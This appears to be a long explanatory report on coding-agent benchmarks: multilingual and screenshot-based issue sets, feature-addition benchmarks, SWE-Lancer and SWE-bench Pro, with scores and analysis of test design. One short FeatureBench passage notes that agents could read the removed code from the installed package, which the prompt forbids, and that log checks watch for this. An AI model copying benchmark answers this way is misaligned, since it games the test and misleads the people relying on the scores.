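To make scores comparable, SWE-rebench's leaderboard ranks models on tasks from the same period. If Nebius hasn't tested a model on the whole period, the model is listed at the bottom of the table without a score. Nebius also stops testing older models, so by February there was no new result for Claude Opus 4.5, which had led the table for October. Microsoft's frozen subsets keep the same tasks, so their scores can be compared from month to month, but those tasks all date from July 2025 or earlier, and current models may have trained on the fixes.

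## Do the results hold in other programming languages, and for issues with screenshots?

The results hold only partly. When the first benchmarks in other languages appeared in 2024 and 2025, models resolved fewer tasks in those languages than in Python, and they resolved only about one in eight JavaScript issues that came with images. Python's lead over JavaScript and TypeScript is fairly well established for agents of that period. The ranking of the other languages is much less certain, because the choice of projects and the scaffold can affect a score more than the language does.

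### Code that has to compile first

Python runs source files directly, and a mistake in one function usually causes no error until other code calls that function. Java, Go, Rust, C and C++ need a compiler, which translates source code before it can run and rejects code with certain mistakes. TypeScript adds declared types to JavaScript, and its type checker can also reject code. In these languages, one misspelt name in a patch can stop the whole build and make every test fail, including tests of code the patch didn't change.

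Compiling also blurs the line between fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Suppose the maintainers of a Go project fix an issue by adding a function called `TrimName`, and test it like this:

```go
func TestTrimName(t *testing.T) {
    if TrimName("alice\n") != "alice" {
        t.Error("line break not removed")
    }
}
```

The old code has no `TrimName`, so the test doesn't compile. Go compiles a package's tests together, so the package's older tests don't run either. SWE-bench counts a test that is missing from the output as failed, so the older tests would count as failing before the gold patch and passing after it. The pipeline would then list them as fail-to-pass tests even though they are unrelated to the issue. A model that gives its function a different name would fail all of them, which is the same flaw as in pylint-4551 but on a larger scale.

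Getting old code to build is another obstacle. A Java project needs the right version of Java's development kit and usually a build tool such as Maven or Gradle, which fetches libraries and compiles the parts in order. *SWE-bench-java* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) started with 1,979 candidate tasks and had 308 left after requiring the code to compile. Kabir, who developed SWE-bench Multilingual with the SWE-bench team, discarded about 30% of the repositories because they wouldn't build locally or took too long to build or test. Benchmarks in these languages therefore favour projects that are easy to build, as the automated collections do.

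The grading program then has to read the test results. Yu and colleagues report in their work on UTBoost that SWE-bench uses a hand-written parser for each repository, averaging 23 lines. Even in Python, one of these parsers parsed a comment as a test. Other languages use other test programs, each with its own output format.

Agents also depend on test tools and containers. For *SWE-PolyBench*, Rashid, Bock and colleagues (2025) adapted three Python-oriented agents to other languages. Aider normally runs a project's existing tests on its own patch. The researchers dropped this step because other languages would have required a test command for every task and a parser for every test program. SWE-agent needs Python 3.11 inside the task's container, even for a Java project, but on 129 tasks the container's system libraries were too old for it. The researchers ran SWE-agent in a generic container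 for those tasks, got patches for 111, and counted the other 18 as failures.

### Five benchmarks beyond Python

All five sets below keep SWE-bench's basic scoring rule.

| Benchmark | Languages | Repositories | Tasks | Grading beyond the basic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-java (August 2024) | Java | 6 | 91 | None |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (October 2024) | JavaScript and TypeScript | 17 | 619 | Compares screenshots in 69 tasks; test split graded privately |
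| Multi-SWE-bench (April 2025) | Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C, C++ | 39 | 1,632 | None |
| SWE-PolyBench (April 2025) | Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python | 21 | 2,110 | Also reports whether the agent changed the right places |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (2025) | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust | 41 | 300 | None |

SWE-bench-java was a first attempt to extend the benchmark to another language. The best agent resolved 9 of the 91 tasks (9.89%). Rashid and colleagues point out that about 85% of the tasks concern Jackson, a family of libraries for reading and writing data formats, so a score reflects an agent's performance on Jackson more than on Java in general.

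Researchers at ByteDance then built a much larger set, *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025). They filtered pull requests from popular, maintained projects much as SWE-bench does. To deal with tests that can't compile, they ran each candidate's test suite three times: on the untouched code, with the new tests added, and with the new tests and the gold patch. The first run shows which older tests worked before the new ones broke the build.

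The pipeline produced 2,456 candidates, which 68 annotators cut to 1,632. Two annotators judged each candidate independently, using questions modelled on those OpenAI had used for SWE-bench Verified. They also sorted the tasks by the time a developer would need: easy (up to 15 minutes), medium (15 minutes to an hour) and hard (more than an hour). Success rates fell steeply from the easy tasks to the hard ones. The later conference version of *Multi-SWE-bench* adds the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 2,132 tasks in eight languages.

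Amazon's SWE-PolyBench started with the largest pool of pull requests of the five benchmarks. Rashid and colleagues collected 377,300 and kept about one in 180. They excluded every repository that SWE-bench uses, as well as pull requests whose tests check newly created files, since a correct solution might put the same code in a file or function with another name. A language model classified the tasks as 1,572 bug fixes, 463 feature requests, 62 refactorings and a handful of others. A subset of 500 tasks is cheaper to run and more balanced, with 125 tasks in each language and only about half of them bug fixes.

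Kabir instead kept SWE-bench Multilingual small so that anyone could run it quickly with the existing SWE-bench tools. Kabir reviewed the issues manually and rejected an issue if it lacked detail, if the developers' solution differed from the one it proposed, if the pull request mixed several issues, or if the tests would reject valid solutions. The final step was to check every remaining task manually by running it with and without its gold patch.

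### One model in four languages

SWE-PolyBench offers the cleanest comparison between Python and other languages, because one team selected all the tasks by the same rules. Rashid and colleagues ran three agents on it, each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its model:

| Agent | Python | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 24.1% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| SWE-agent | 24.1% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 10.2% |
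| Agentless | 20.1% | 10.9% | 7.2% | 4.7% |

All three did best in Python. Aider's Python score is higher than its JavaScript and TypeScript scores by more than three times the standard error of each difference, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The gap between Python and Java is only about twice its standard error, because the set has just 165 Java tasks and 199 Python tasks.

The size of the changes doesn't account for this order. Rashid and colleagues counted how many classes and functions each gold patch changes. (A class groups data with the functions that work on it.) The average is 9.8 in Java, 5.8 in Python, 2.6 in JavaScript and 2.1 in TypeScript. Java tasks require the most extensive changes, yet all three agents resolved more of them than of the TypeScript tasks. Across the whole set, though, Aider did worse on larger changes, resolving 17.7% of the tasks whose gold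 patch edits one file and 8.0% of those whose patch edits three. The researchers had no human labels for test quality, so overly strict tests may cause part of that drop.

The scaffold explains some of the gap between languages. Moving from Python to TypeScript cut Aider's score by a little under half and Agentless's by three quarters, although both used the same model. Rashid and colleagues suggest that the rest of the gap reflects how much of each language was in the models' training data. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

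The Python tasks in SWE-PolyBench are not easy either. The 24.1% score is well below the 33.83% that the best system had by then reached on the full SWE-bench, whose repositories agent developers knew well. The gold patches for SWE-PolyBench's Python tasks also change more classes and functions than those in SWE-bench, 5.8 against 3.5.

### Did the agent look in the right place?

A resolve rate doesn't show whether an agent failed to find the fault or found it and wrote a bad fix. SWE-PolyBench adds two measures to separate these. If $E^*$ is the set of places that the gold patch changes and $\hat E$ the set that the agent's patch changes, then

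$$\text{recall}=\frac{|E^*\cap\hat E|}{|E^*|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|E^*\cap\hat E|}{|\hat E|}.$$

Recall is the share of the right places that the agent changed, and precision is the share of its changes that fell in right places. A place can be a file or, in a finer version, a node in the file's syntax tree, which is the nested outline that a parser makes of a program, with classes inside files and functions inside classes. In the finer version, only the innermost class or function that a change touches counts.

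Django's username fix shows how file-level and node-level scores differ. The gold patch changes two classes in one file. A patch that repairs only the ASCII check has 100% precision and recall at file level, since it edits the right file and no other. At node level its precision is still 100%, but its recall is 50% because it changes only one of the two classes.

Agentless had a file recall of 60.9% in Python and 17.5% in TypeScript. In Python it found most of the right files but resolved only a fifth of the tasks, so its main difficulty there was writing the fix. In TypeScript it seldom found the right file. SWE-agent reached 51.6% recall on the Java tasks, the highest figure for any language except Python. These measures compare an agent with one human solution, so a correct patch that solves the problem elsewhere in the code scores badly.

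### Is the language to blame?

Kabir tested SWE-agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit of $2.50 per task. SWE-agent resolved 43% of the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual and 63% of those in SWE-bench Verified, which are all in Python. Kabir concluded that models are more proficient in Python than in other languages. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, because the two sets also differ in their projects and in how people screened the tasks.

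Researchers also ran the same model on Multi-SWE-bench, once with a multilingual version of the agent OpenHands and once with a multilingual version of SWE-agent. The results by language show how little a single figure means:

| Language | Multi-SWE-bench, OpenHands | Multi-SWE-bench, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 21.9% | 23.4% | 53.5% |
| Rust | 15.9% | 6.7% | 58.1% |
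| C++ | 14.7% | 11.6% | 33.3% |
| C | 8.6% | 8.6% | 26.7% |
| Go | 7.5% | 5.4% | 31.0% |
| JavaScript | 5.1% | 4.8% | 34.9% (with TypeScript) |
| TypeScript | 2.2% | 11.2% | 34.9% (with JavaScript) |
| PHP | not included | not included | 48.8% |
| Ruby | not included | not included | 43.2% |
| All tasks | 9.3% | 8.4% | 42.7% |

With SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 58% of the Rust tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual and 7% in the other benchmark. The gaps between languages within each benchmark are much smaller. The main reason is probably that Kabir selected clear issues with small fixes for SWE-bench Multilingual. Its median gold patch changes only 10 lines, which Kabir lists as a limitation.

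For some languages, the score depends heavily on the scaffold. On Multi-SWE-bench, replacing OpenHands with SWE-agent multiplied the TypeScript score by five and cut the Rust score by more than half, which moved Rust from second to fifth among the seven languages.

*Multi-SWE-bench* also takes most of its tasks in some languages from a single project. GitHub's command-line tool supplies 397 of the 428 Go tasks, the web framework Svelte 272 of the 356 JavaScript tasks, and the interface library Material UI 174 of the 224 TypeScript tasks. A low Go score therefore mostly reflects poor results on GitHub's tool.

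SWE-bench Multilingual spreads its tasks more evenly over projects, but it has few of them. The SWE-bench page for the set lists between 12 tasks (C++) and 44 (Ruby) per language, counting JavaScript and TypeScript together, so a single C++ task changes the C++ score by more than 8 points. For a language with 43 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 7.6 points. If language made no difference, a spread as wide as the one Kabir found across seven groups (with C and C++ combined) would still occur by chance about one time in thirty. That calculation treats the tasks as independent, but tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together, so the true probability is higher.

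Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27 points higher on Rust than on Go. It resolved only 2 of 14 tasks from Caddy, a web server written in Go, and all 5 from Nushell, a command-line shell written in Rust. Without these two projects, the scores are 39% for Go and 53% for Rust, and the gap shrinks to 13 points. Picking out the most extreme projects after seeing the results exaggerates their influence, but two repositories out of 41 can still account for about half of an apparent difference between languages.

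Patch size doesn't explain the gap here either. Kabir found that Rust solutions changed more lines on average than those in other languages, yet the agent scored highest on Rust. The agent resolved none of the 5 tasks from the JavaScript compiler Babel, where the median fix changes 2 lines. It resolved 4 of the 7 tasks from Axum, a Rust library for web servers, where the median fix changes 64 lines in 4 files. Line counts are a crude measure of difficulty, but SWE-bench Multilingual has no human time estimates to use instead.

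The agent's scores don't seem to come from recalling old fixes either. It resolved 42% of the tasks from 2021 or earlier, 46% of those from 2024 and 44% of those from 2025, though only 16 tasks are from 2025.

Across these benchmarks, agents using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet did best in Python. They also did better in Java than in JavaScript, TypeScript or Go wherever the same agent attempted both. Java's lead doesn't hold for every model, since Aider did very slightly better in TypeScript than in Java on SWE-PolyBench with either of two weaker models. The evidence for Python's lead is weaker than it looks, because the Python figure on Multi-SWE-bench (52.2% with OpenHands) comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks had gone through a different and stricter filter. Of these benchmarks, only SWE-PolyBench selects its Python tasks the same way as its tasks in other languages.

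### Scores in 2026

SWE-bench Multilingual is still in use. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a developer's report from August 2026 on a model for scientific work, runs it with mini-SWE-agent.

In November, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in *SWE-Trail* to compare ways of collecting training data. They trained an open model, Ling-3.0-flash-base, on 1,500 recorded runs of another agent. It resolved 63.33% of the 300 tasks after ordinary training and 65.67% after training on runs collected with their method. The model has 124 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active at a time, and scored more than 20 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in 2025. The training runs came from repositories outside the benchmark, so they didn't include fixes from the tested projects, but the base model's earlier training data may have.

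Their statistics also show the limits of 300 tasks. One comparison between two versions of the method gave a gain of 2.2 points, averaged over three separately trained models, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 4.6. If all 300 tasks can barely detect a difference of two points, the 42 Go tasks or the 43 Rust tasks can reliably detect only a very large one.

### Issues with screenshots

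Many bug reports about websites, charts and maps make little sense without a picture. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 5.6% of SWE-bench tasks contain an image. It introduces a benchmark of JavaScript projects in which every task has an image or video in its issue or its tests. The projects include tools for interface design, diagrams, data charts, interactive maps and syntax highlighting.

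The researchers started from 135,000 pull requests in 17 repositories and found 1,478 candidates with images. Preparing an environment took about ten hours of manual work per repository, and only 679 candidates would install and run. They ran each of these ten times to remove tests with inconsistent results, then inspected the rest by hand. This left 619 tasks, with 102 for development and 517 for testing. The SWE-bench website now lists 480 tasks.

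The SWE-bench team keeps the tests for the test split private and grades submissions itself, which makes it harder to train a model on the tests or tune an agent to them. A model could still recall the solutions, because the original pull requests are public on GitHub.

Nearly half of the 862 images in the issues are website screenshots. Others show code, error messages, diagrams or maps. In 67 tasks from Carbon, a set of interface components, the user supplied one picture of the faulty result and one of the expected result. The tests for 69 tasks include a visual check, which opens the page in a browser and compares a screenshot with a reference image pixel by pixel. This check can catch a misplaced button that an ordinary test would miss, but it may also reject a sensible layout repair because some pixels differ from the reference.

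The best result in 2024 was 12.2%, when the best agent on SWE-bench Lite had resolved 43% of its tasks. Images are only one reason for the gap. Annotators estimated that 44% of the tasks would take a developer more than an hour, compared with 9% in SWE-bench Verified. The median gold patch changes 27 lines in two files.

To measure how much the images help, Yang and colleagues removed them and reran the agents on the development split. SWE-agent's score fell from 16% to 13% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 11% to 8% with GPT-4o, a drop of about three tasks each. The Claude score fell further, from 17.6% to 8.8%, on tasks where annotators had judged the images necessary. The agent still resolved some of these tasks without the images, so either the text contained more clues than the annotators thought or the bug was easy to find in the code. On tasks where the images seemed unnecessary, the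 score doubled without them, from 11.1% to 22.2%, but each of these percentages is based on few tasks.

Tools for viewing web pages had mixed effects. Yang and colleagues gave one version of SWE-agent a browser and a screenshot tool. With GPT-4o, this version built the website and took a screenshot of it in 38% of the development tasks, and it did slightly better on the development set than the version without these tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the tools. Almost three times as many runs hit their cost limit, because reproducing a visual fault takes many steps before the repair begins.

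### Agents built around Python

Yang and colleagues tried to run the four leading open-source systems from the SWE-bench leaderboard on these tasks. They dropped two, AutoCodeRover and Moatless, because adapting the Python-specific search tools would have meant writing largely new systems.

Agentless was only slightly easier to adapt. In the first of its fixed steps, it uses a Python library to outline the classes and functions in each file. The model then chooses from this outline which code to repair. Unmodified, Agentless resolved none of the development tasks. The researchers replaced the library with a standard JavaScript parser, but Agentless still resolved none because later steps required an outline in the shape that Python code produces. They then spent 15 hours writing their own parser. With it, Agentless resolved 3.1% of the test split with GPT-4o and 6.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

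One failed task shows what went wrong. Grommet, a library of interface components, has a component called `Tab` with a bug. JavaScript programmers can define such a component by giving a name to an unnamed function, roughly like this:

```js
const Tab = (props) => { /* draw the tab */ };
```

Agentless looks for functions and classes with definitions like those in Python, so it overlooked `Tab` and left it out of the model's input. The model treated the component as missing and wrote a new one, whereas the gold patch makes a small change to the existing code. When the researchers showed GPT-4o the raw file, it could read the code and identified `Tab` as the faulty part.

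SWE-agent makes few assumptions about the programming language, because the model itself searches, opens and edits files. Its original version, designed for Python, resolved 12.0% of the test split with GPT-4o and 12.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Versions with a JavaScript syntax checker or a browser did no better overall. A low score for Agentless on JavaScript is therefore mainly evidence about Agentless. The same applies to its 4.7% on the TypeScript tasks of SWE-PolyBench, even though Rashid and colleagues had given it a new parser.

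Tailoring an agent to a programming language can also improve its results. IBM Research's *IBM’s software engineering agent tops the Multi-SWE-bench leaderboard for Java* describes an agent for Java issues that took the first two places on that leaderboard. One entry used a leading commercial model, and the other used open models that made extra attempts.

Many real changes involve more than one language, while these benchmarks treat each language separately. In SWE-bench Multimodal, 28% of the gold patches edit more than one type of file, such as TypeScript and a style sheet. *Multi-CoLoR* (Vats, De and colleagues, 2026), a study of bug reports at the chip maker AMD, describes industrial codebases that combine a C++ core with Python connectors and screens written in QML, an interface language that none of the five benchmarks covers.

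## Can models add features as well as fix bugs?

Models score much lower on adding features than on fixing bugs. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 11.0% of its feature tasks and 74.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But feature tasks tend to be much larger and have many more tests, and these differences probably account for much of the gap.

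### Testing a function that doesn't exist yet

Zhou and colleagues put the share of feature requests in SWE-bench at 18 to 22%, and Brand and Denain counted 9% in Verified. Few tasks in either set require much new structure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *FEA-Bench* that the average gold patch adds 0.73 functions in the full SWE-bench and 0.25 in Verified.

This is partly because SWE-bench filters out tests that call functions found only in the gold patch. The rule makes sense for bug fixes, but a new feature often needs a new function, and a test has to call it by name.

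Suppose a user of a cooking library asks for a way to adjust a recipe for a different number of people. The maintainers write a function called `scale_recipe` and test it like this:

```python
from recipes import scale_recipe

def test_scale_recipe():
    soup = {"carrots": 4, "onions": 2}
    result = scale_recipe(soup, serves=4, people=6)
    assert result == {"carrots": 6, "onions": 3}
```

A model adding a feature might name its function `resize` when the test uses another name, or put it in a different file. Either design could suit the user, but the test would fail at its first line. The benchmark's makers can avoid this by telling the model the function's name, location and inputs, though they then make part of the design decision for it.

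Feature requests also give an agent less to work from than bug reports do. *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (2026) points out that a feature request comes without a fault signal. An agent fixing a bug can start with a script that reproduces the bug, and it knows the fix should change the script's result. When adding a feature, the agent first has to decide what its script should check.

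### FEA-Bench supplies the signatures

Li and colleagues took their tasks from pull requests, as SWE-bench does, but dropped the filter on missing names. A pull request qualified if it added at least one function or class, these additions made up more than a quarter of the edited lines, and GPT-4o classified it as a new feature. This produced 1,401 tasks from 83 Python repositories. The average reference change edits 128.5 lines, 87.1 of them in new functions and classes.

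The prompt includes the text of the pull request and any linked issue, along with the signature of each new function or class. A signature gives a function's name and inputs, such as `scale_recipe(recipe, serves, people)`. A more detailed version of the prompt adds the developers' descriptions of the new code. Every prompt includes the files where the new code belongs, so the model doesn't have to find them.

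DeepSeek-R1 did best on FEA-Bench, resolving 10.5% of the tasks. Each model wrote a single response and couldn't run any code. A version of R1 had scored far higher on SWE-bench Verified, but with scaffolds.

GPT-4 Turbo allows a closer comparison. With retrieved files and one attempt, it resolved 3.1% of FEA-Bench, while an earlier version had resolved 1.3% of the full SWE-bench in a similar set-up. However, FEA-Bench let models write snippets of the code before and after each edit, which is easier than writing a formal patch. In another test, this change alone raised GPT-4o's score from 1.9% to 6.1%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that adding features is easier than fixing bugs, but it does suggest that scores on FEA-Bench are low largely because of the one-attempt set-up.

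R1 resolved 19.0% of the tasks with one new function, 8.2% of those with two and 5.5% of those with three or more, which shows that large features are harder than small ones. Li and colleagues conclude from these results that adding features is harder than fixing bugs, but the results don't include a comparison with bug fixes.

### NoCode-bench uses documentation as the request

*Doc2Feat-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explores whether someone could add a feature to a program just by updating its public documentation. The model receives the codebase and the developers' changes to the documentation, and has to write code to match. The benchmark was originally called NoCode-bench and was renamed for a conference version in October 2026.

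The researchers found features through release notes, which list the changes in each version of a project. Ten of the 12 SWE-bench repositories label features in these notes and link them to pull requests. The researchers obtained 634 tasks from 3,263 such pull requests. In each task, the developers had changed the code, tests and documentation together. The average reference change edits 179 lines in 2.65 files.

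Documentation often mentions the names that users need, but not always all the names in the tests. In 276 of the tasks, or 44%, running the tests on the old code produces the kind of error that SWE-bench's filter looked for. Jiang and colleagues kept these tasks and wrote a program to find the missing names. If $N_c$ is the set of names that the developers added to the code, $N_t$ the set they added to the tests, and $D$ the set of names in the documentation change, the hints are

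$$H=(N_c\cap N_t)\setminus D.$$

If the cooking library's manual said only that users can now scale recipes, `scale_recipe` would be in $H$. Evaluators can include these hints in the prompt or omit them. The hints contain only names, so a model could still choose different inputs and fail.

Five annotators reviewed 238 tasks to build a human-checked subset, with two of them rating each task on scales adapted from OpenAI's 2024 review. They rejected 124 tasks and kept 114. The most common problem with the text was that the documentation change was only a brief changelog entry. One entry lists `n_clusters=None` as a newly accepted setting for a clustering tool in scikit-learn, but leaves out what the tool should then do. Of the 73 tasks with unsuitable tests, about 30% had tests that covered only basic behaviour, so an incomplete feature might pass. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues note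 that changes of around 180 lines are also hard to check by hand.

Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba, got the best result in the 2026 version, using the agent OpenHands. It resolved 43 of the 114 tasks (37.7%), compared with 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.4% on the 2026 version and 70.4% on Verified.

Some of this gap comes from the scaffold. Across eight models, OpenHands produced a usable patch for only 68% of the tasks on average, often because the record of the agent's work grew too long for the model to process. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 12.3% of the tasks in Agentless but none in OpenHands, because it wrote its OpenHands commands in the wrong format.

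Changes across several files account for more of the gap. Qwen3-Coder resolved 52.5% of the tasks whose reference change edits one file, but 20.8% of the rest. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one file, so 52.5% is the fairer figure to compare with 69.6%. That comparison narrows the gap from 32 points to 17.

### Removing a feature from working code

Developers may spread one feature over several pull requests. In two benchmarks, the model has to rebuild a feature that was removed from a finished program, which avoids the need to piece those pull requests together.

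For *SWE-Dev*, Du, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran test files from 1,072 Python packages and recorded which functions each test used, directly or indirectly. They removed the main functions and had GPT-4o write a requirements document from the tests and the functions' own descriptions. The document gives the model being tested the folder layout, the purpose of the feature and details of the missing functions. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 39 repositories. The missing code averages 109 lines in the easier half and 172 in the harder half. Another 14,000 tasks, from other projects, are for training.

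Among models that wrote a single response, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on the harder half, with 22.5%. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 56.4% on the harder half and 86.3% on the easier half. That averages 71%, close to the roughly 70% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached on SWE-bench Verified with a custom scaffold. However, the 56.4% may not be a plain resolve rate, since the exact figure is 56.44%, and 56.44% of 250 tasks isn't a whole number. The benchmark is also more lenient. Zhou and colleagues found that it has no pass-to-pass tests, so a model can rebuild the feature, break something else and still pass.

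FeatureBench addresses that weakness. Zhou and colleagues also trace which functions a test file uses, but they run tests for other features too and keep any function those tests use. If `scale_recipe` calls a rounding function that the library's shopping list also uses, they keep the rounding function. After removing the feature, they check that the other features still work and that the removed feature's tests fail. They then restore the code and check that all the tests pass.

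Their pipeline produced 3,825 environments, from which they selected 200 tasks in 24 repositories. Each task requires more than 100 lines of code and has at least 10 tests. The prompt tells the model where each required function belongs, its inputs and outputs, and how it should behave. In about five sixths of the tasks, the agent works in the project with the feature removed. In the rest, the agent gets no code from the project.

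| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Average lines in the reference change | Best score | Same model on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEA-Bench | 1,401 | 83 | 128.5 | 10.5% (DeepSeek-R1, one response) | 33% or 57.6% (a version of R1, with scaffolds) |
| NoCode-bench, checked subset | 114 | 10 | 179 | 37.7% (Qwen3-Coder) | 69.6% |
| SWE-Dev, harder half | 250 | 39 in the whole set | 172 | 56.4% (Claude Opus 4.1) | no matching run |
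| FeatureBench | 200 | 24 | 790 | 12.5% (GPT-5.1-Codex) | 74.4% (Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 11.0% here) |

The code that FeatureBench removes is still public, so an agent could install the published package and read the answer. The prompt forbids this, and a program searches each run's log for signs that the agent opened files in Python's library folder. The search wouldn't catch an agent that found the code elsewhere, or a model that remembered it. The low scores suggest that neither happens often enough to make the tasks easy.

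In July 2026, *CodeSpec* (2026) compared agents on FeatureBench and listed a faster 100-task version alongside the full set.

### Why the scores are so low

In OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder resolved 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 37.7% of the checked NoCode-bench tasks and 3.5% of FeatureBench. The reference changes average 14, 179 and 790 lines, respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved only 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses, so unfamiliar projects don't explain the drop. However, all four feature benchmarks contain only features, so they can't be used to compare a feature with a bug fix of the same size.

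The scoring rule also penalises large tasks. In FeatureBench tasks set in an existing project, an average of 63 fail-to-pass tests must all pass, while the median SWE-bench task has one. An agent that got each of 63 independent behaviours right 98% of the time would get all of them right in only 28% of tasks. Real tests tend to fail together, so the effect is smaller in practice, but partial success is common. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 43% of the fail-to-pass tests in an average task but resolved 11.0% of the tasks.

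Zhou and colleagues tested how much the interface descriptions help by removing them from 30 tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex then solved five tasks instead of six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved one instead of three. A change of one or two tasks could easily be chance, though the researchers see it as proof that clear interfaces are critical. More surprisingly, GPT-5.1-Codex still solved five tasks without the names given in the descriptions. It may have inferred them from the surrounding code, or reproduced them from its training data, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only` in Django.

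Showing the agents the grading tests made a far bigger difference. On the same 30 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's successes rose from 3 to 18 and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 6 to 19. The models could therefore write most of this code when they could check it against the right tests. The tests may also have revealed requirements missing from the prompts, but when an engineer revised the 30 prompts, GPT-5.1-Codex's total rose by only one task and Gemini's did not rise. Without the tests, the agents probably struggled mainly to tell when the feature was complete and correct.

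### How the agents fail

Models struggle with changes that span several files in both NoCode-bench and FeatureBench. When Claude Opus 4.5 failed a FeatureBench task, the most common error was NameError, which Python raises when code uses an undefined name. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to agents editing one file without restoring its connections to others. The agents also guessed what a component in another file could do instead of opening the file to check.

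Jiang and colleagues examined 160 failed attempts at NoCode-bench tasks. In 63, the agent added the feature by rewriting code that an existing feature used. The task in pylint-7869, for example, was to add an option to leave out the heading that names the module Pylint is checking. The developers added a separate class for reports without a heading, but DeepSeek-V3 changed the class that produces coloured reports. Its patch passed every fail-to-pass test but failed the task because it broke many pass-to-pass tests.

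In 53 of the 160 attempts, the agent misunderstood when the program should raise an error or suppress one. In 32, it misread a limit or condition in the documentation. Both are mistakes about what the feature should do, and a model can make them even when it knows every function name.

Some failures have little to do with adding features. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's failures on FeatureBench involved commands with the wrong parameter names, such as `path` where the tool required `file_path`. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar trouble on NoCode-bench. A scaffold that accepted both names might raise a model's score without improving its programming.

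### Larger features in 2026

Newer models still struggle when a task includes several connected features. *RoadmapBench* (2026) tests whether agents can make the planned changes between two versions of a project. It has 115 tasks from 17 repositories in five languages. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, resolved 39.1% of the tasks. Agents often completed some of the planned changes but failed to make them work together.

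The tasks in *LoLBench* (2026) are long development proposals for large software systems. The best of 28 agents used Claude Opus 5 and resolved 14% of the tasks, although that model scores 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The median agent resolved 2%. Even the best agent completed only 26.3% of the sections in the proposals. Scores varied about 2.6 times as much between models as between scaffolds, so a better scaffold alone probably won't close the gap.

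Features also change after their first release. *FeatureArc* (October 2026) tests agents on features that develop in stages. It distinguishes between faults carried over from an earlier stage and faults introduced by a later edit. The agents it compares include some built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Testing the product in a browser

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, avoids the problem of function names by testing the finished product. It consists of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with payments totalling $1 million, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). For the coding jobs, a test script uses the product in a web browser, much as a customer would.

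On a recipe website, such a script could open the soup page, enter 6 as the number of people and check that the page now lists 6 carrots, whatever function names the code uses. The script still has to find the right box, so a sound design with an unexpected label or layout might fail. Browser tests also don't suit a library such as SymPy, which has no screen to operate. Other benchmark makers keep code-level tests. Some list the required interfaces, as in SWE-bench Pro, while others adapt the tests to each submitted patch or write the request and tests together from scratch.

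SWE-Lancer also reports how much money a model would have earned. If job $i$ pays $w_i$ dollars, and $r_i$ is 1 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails, its earnings are

$$E=\sum_i w_i r_i.$$

A $1,000 job therefore counts as much as twenty $50 jobs. This scoring gives more weight to work that clients valued highly, but a price can reflect urgency or a shortage of applicants as well as difficulty. Two models with the same earnings may also have solved very different numbers of jobs. When the benchmark was released, the leading models failed most of the jobs.

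*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups SWE-Lancer with SWE-bench Pro as a test of harder and longer tasks. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* used SWE-Lancer as the model for a cheaper, automated benchmark of more than 1,100 freelance-style tasks. It estimates an average price of $306 per task and a total value of about $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at that price would total only about $337,000. SWE-Lancer uses the amounts attached to real jobs rather than estimates.

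## Did SWE-bench Pro repair the faults of SWE-bench Verified?

SWE-bench Pro repaired some of the faults of SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are larger, no single project dominates the score, and models seem to have memorized fewer of the solutions. But its tests were no more reliable. In July 2026, ten months after the release, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. In October, the benchmark's makers published a new version after repairing or dropping two thirds of those tasks.

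### Larger tasks from less familiar code

Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, set out to fix two weaknesses of earlier benchmarks: models had probably trained on the repositories, and many tasks were trivial. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines.

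The new benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source of the code | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects with copyleft licences | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other projects with copyleft licences | Scale AI keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code bought from startups | Scale AI keeps the tasks private but publishes scores |

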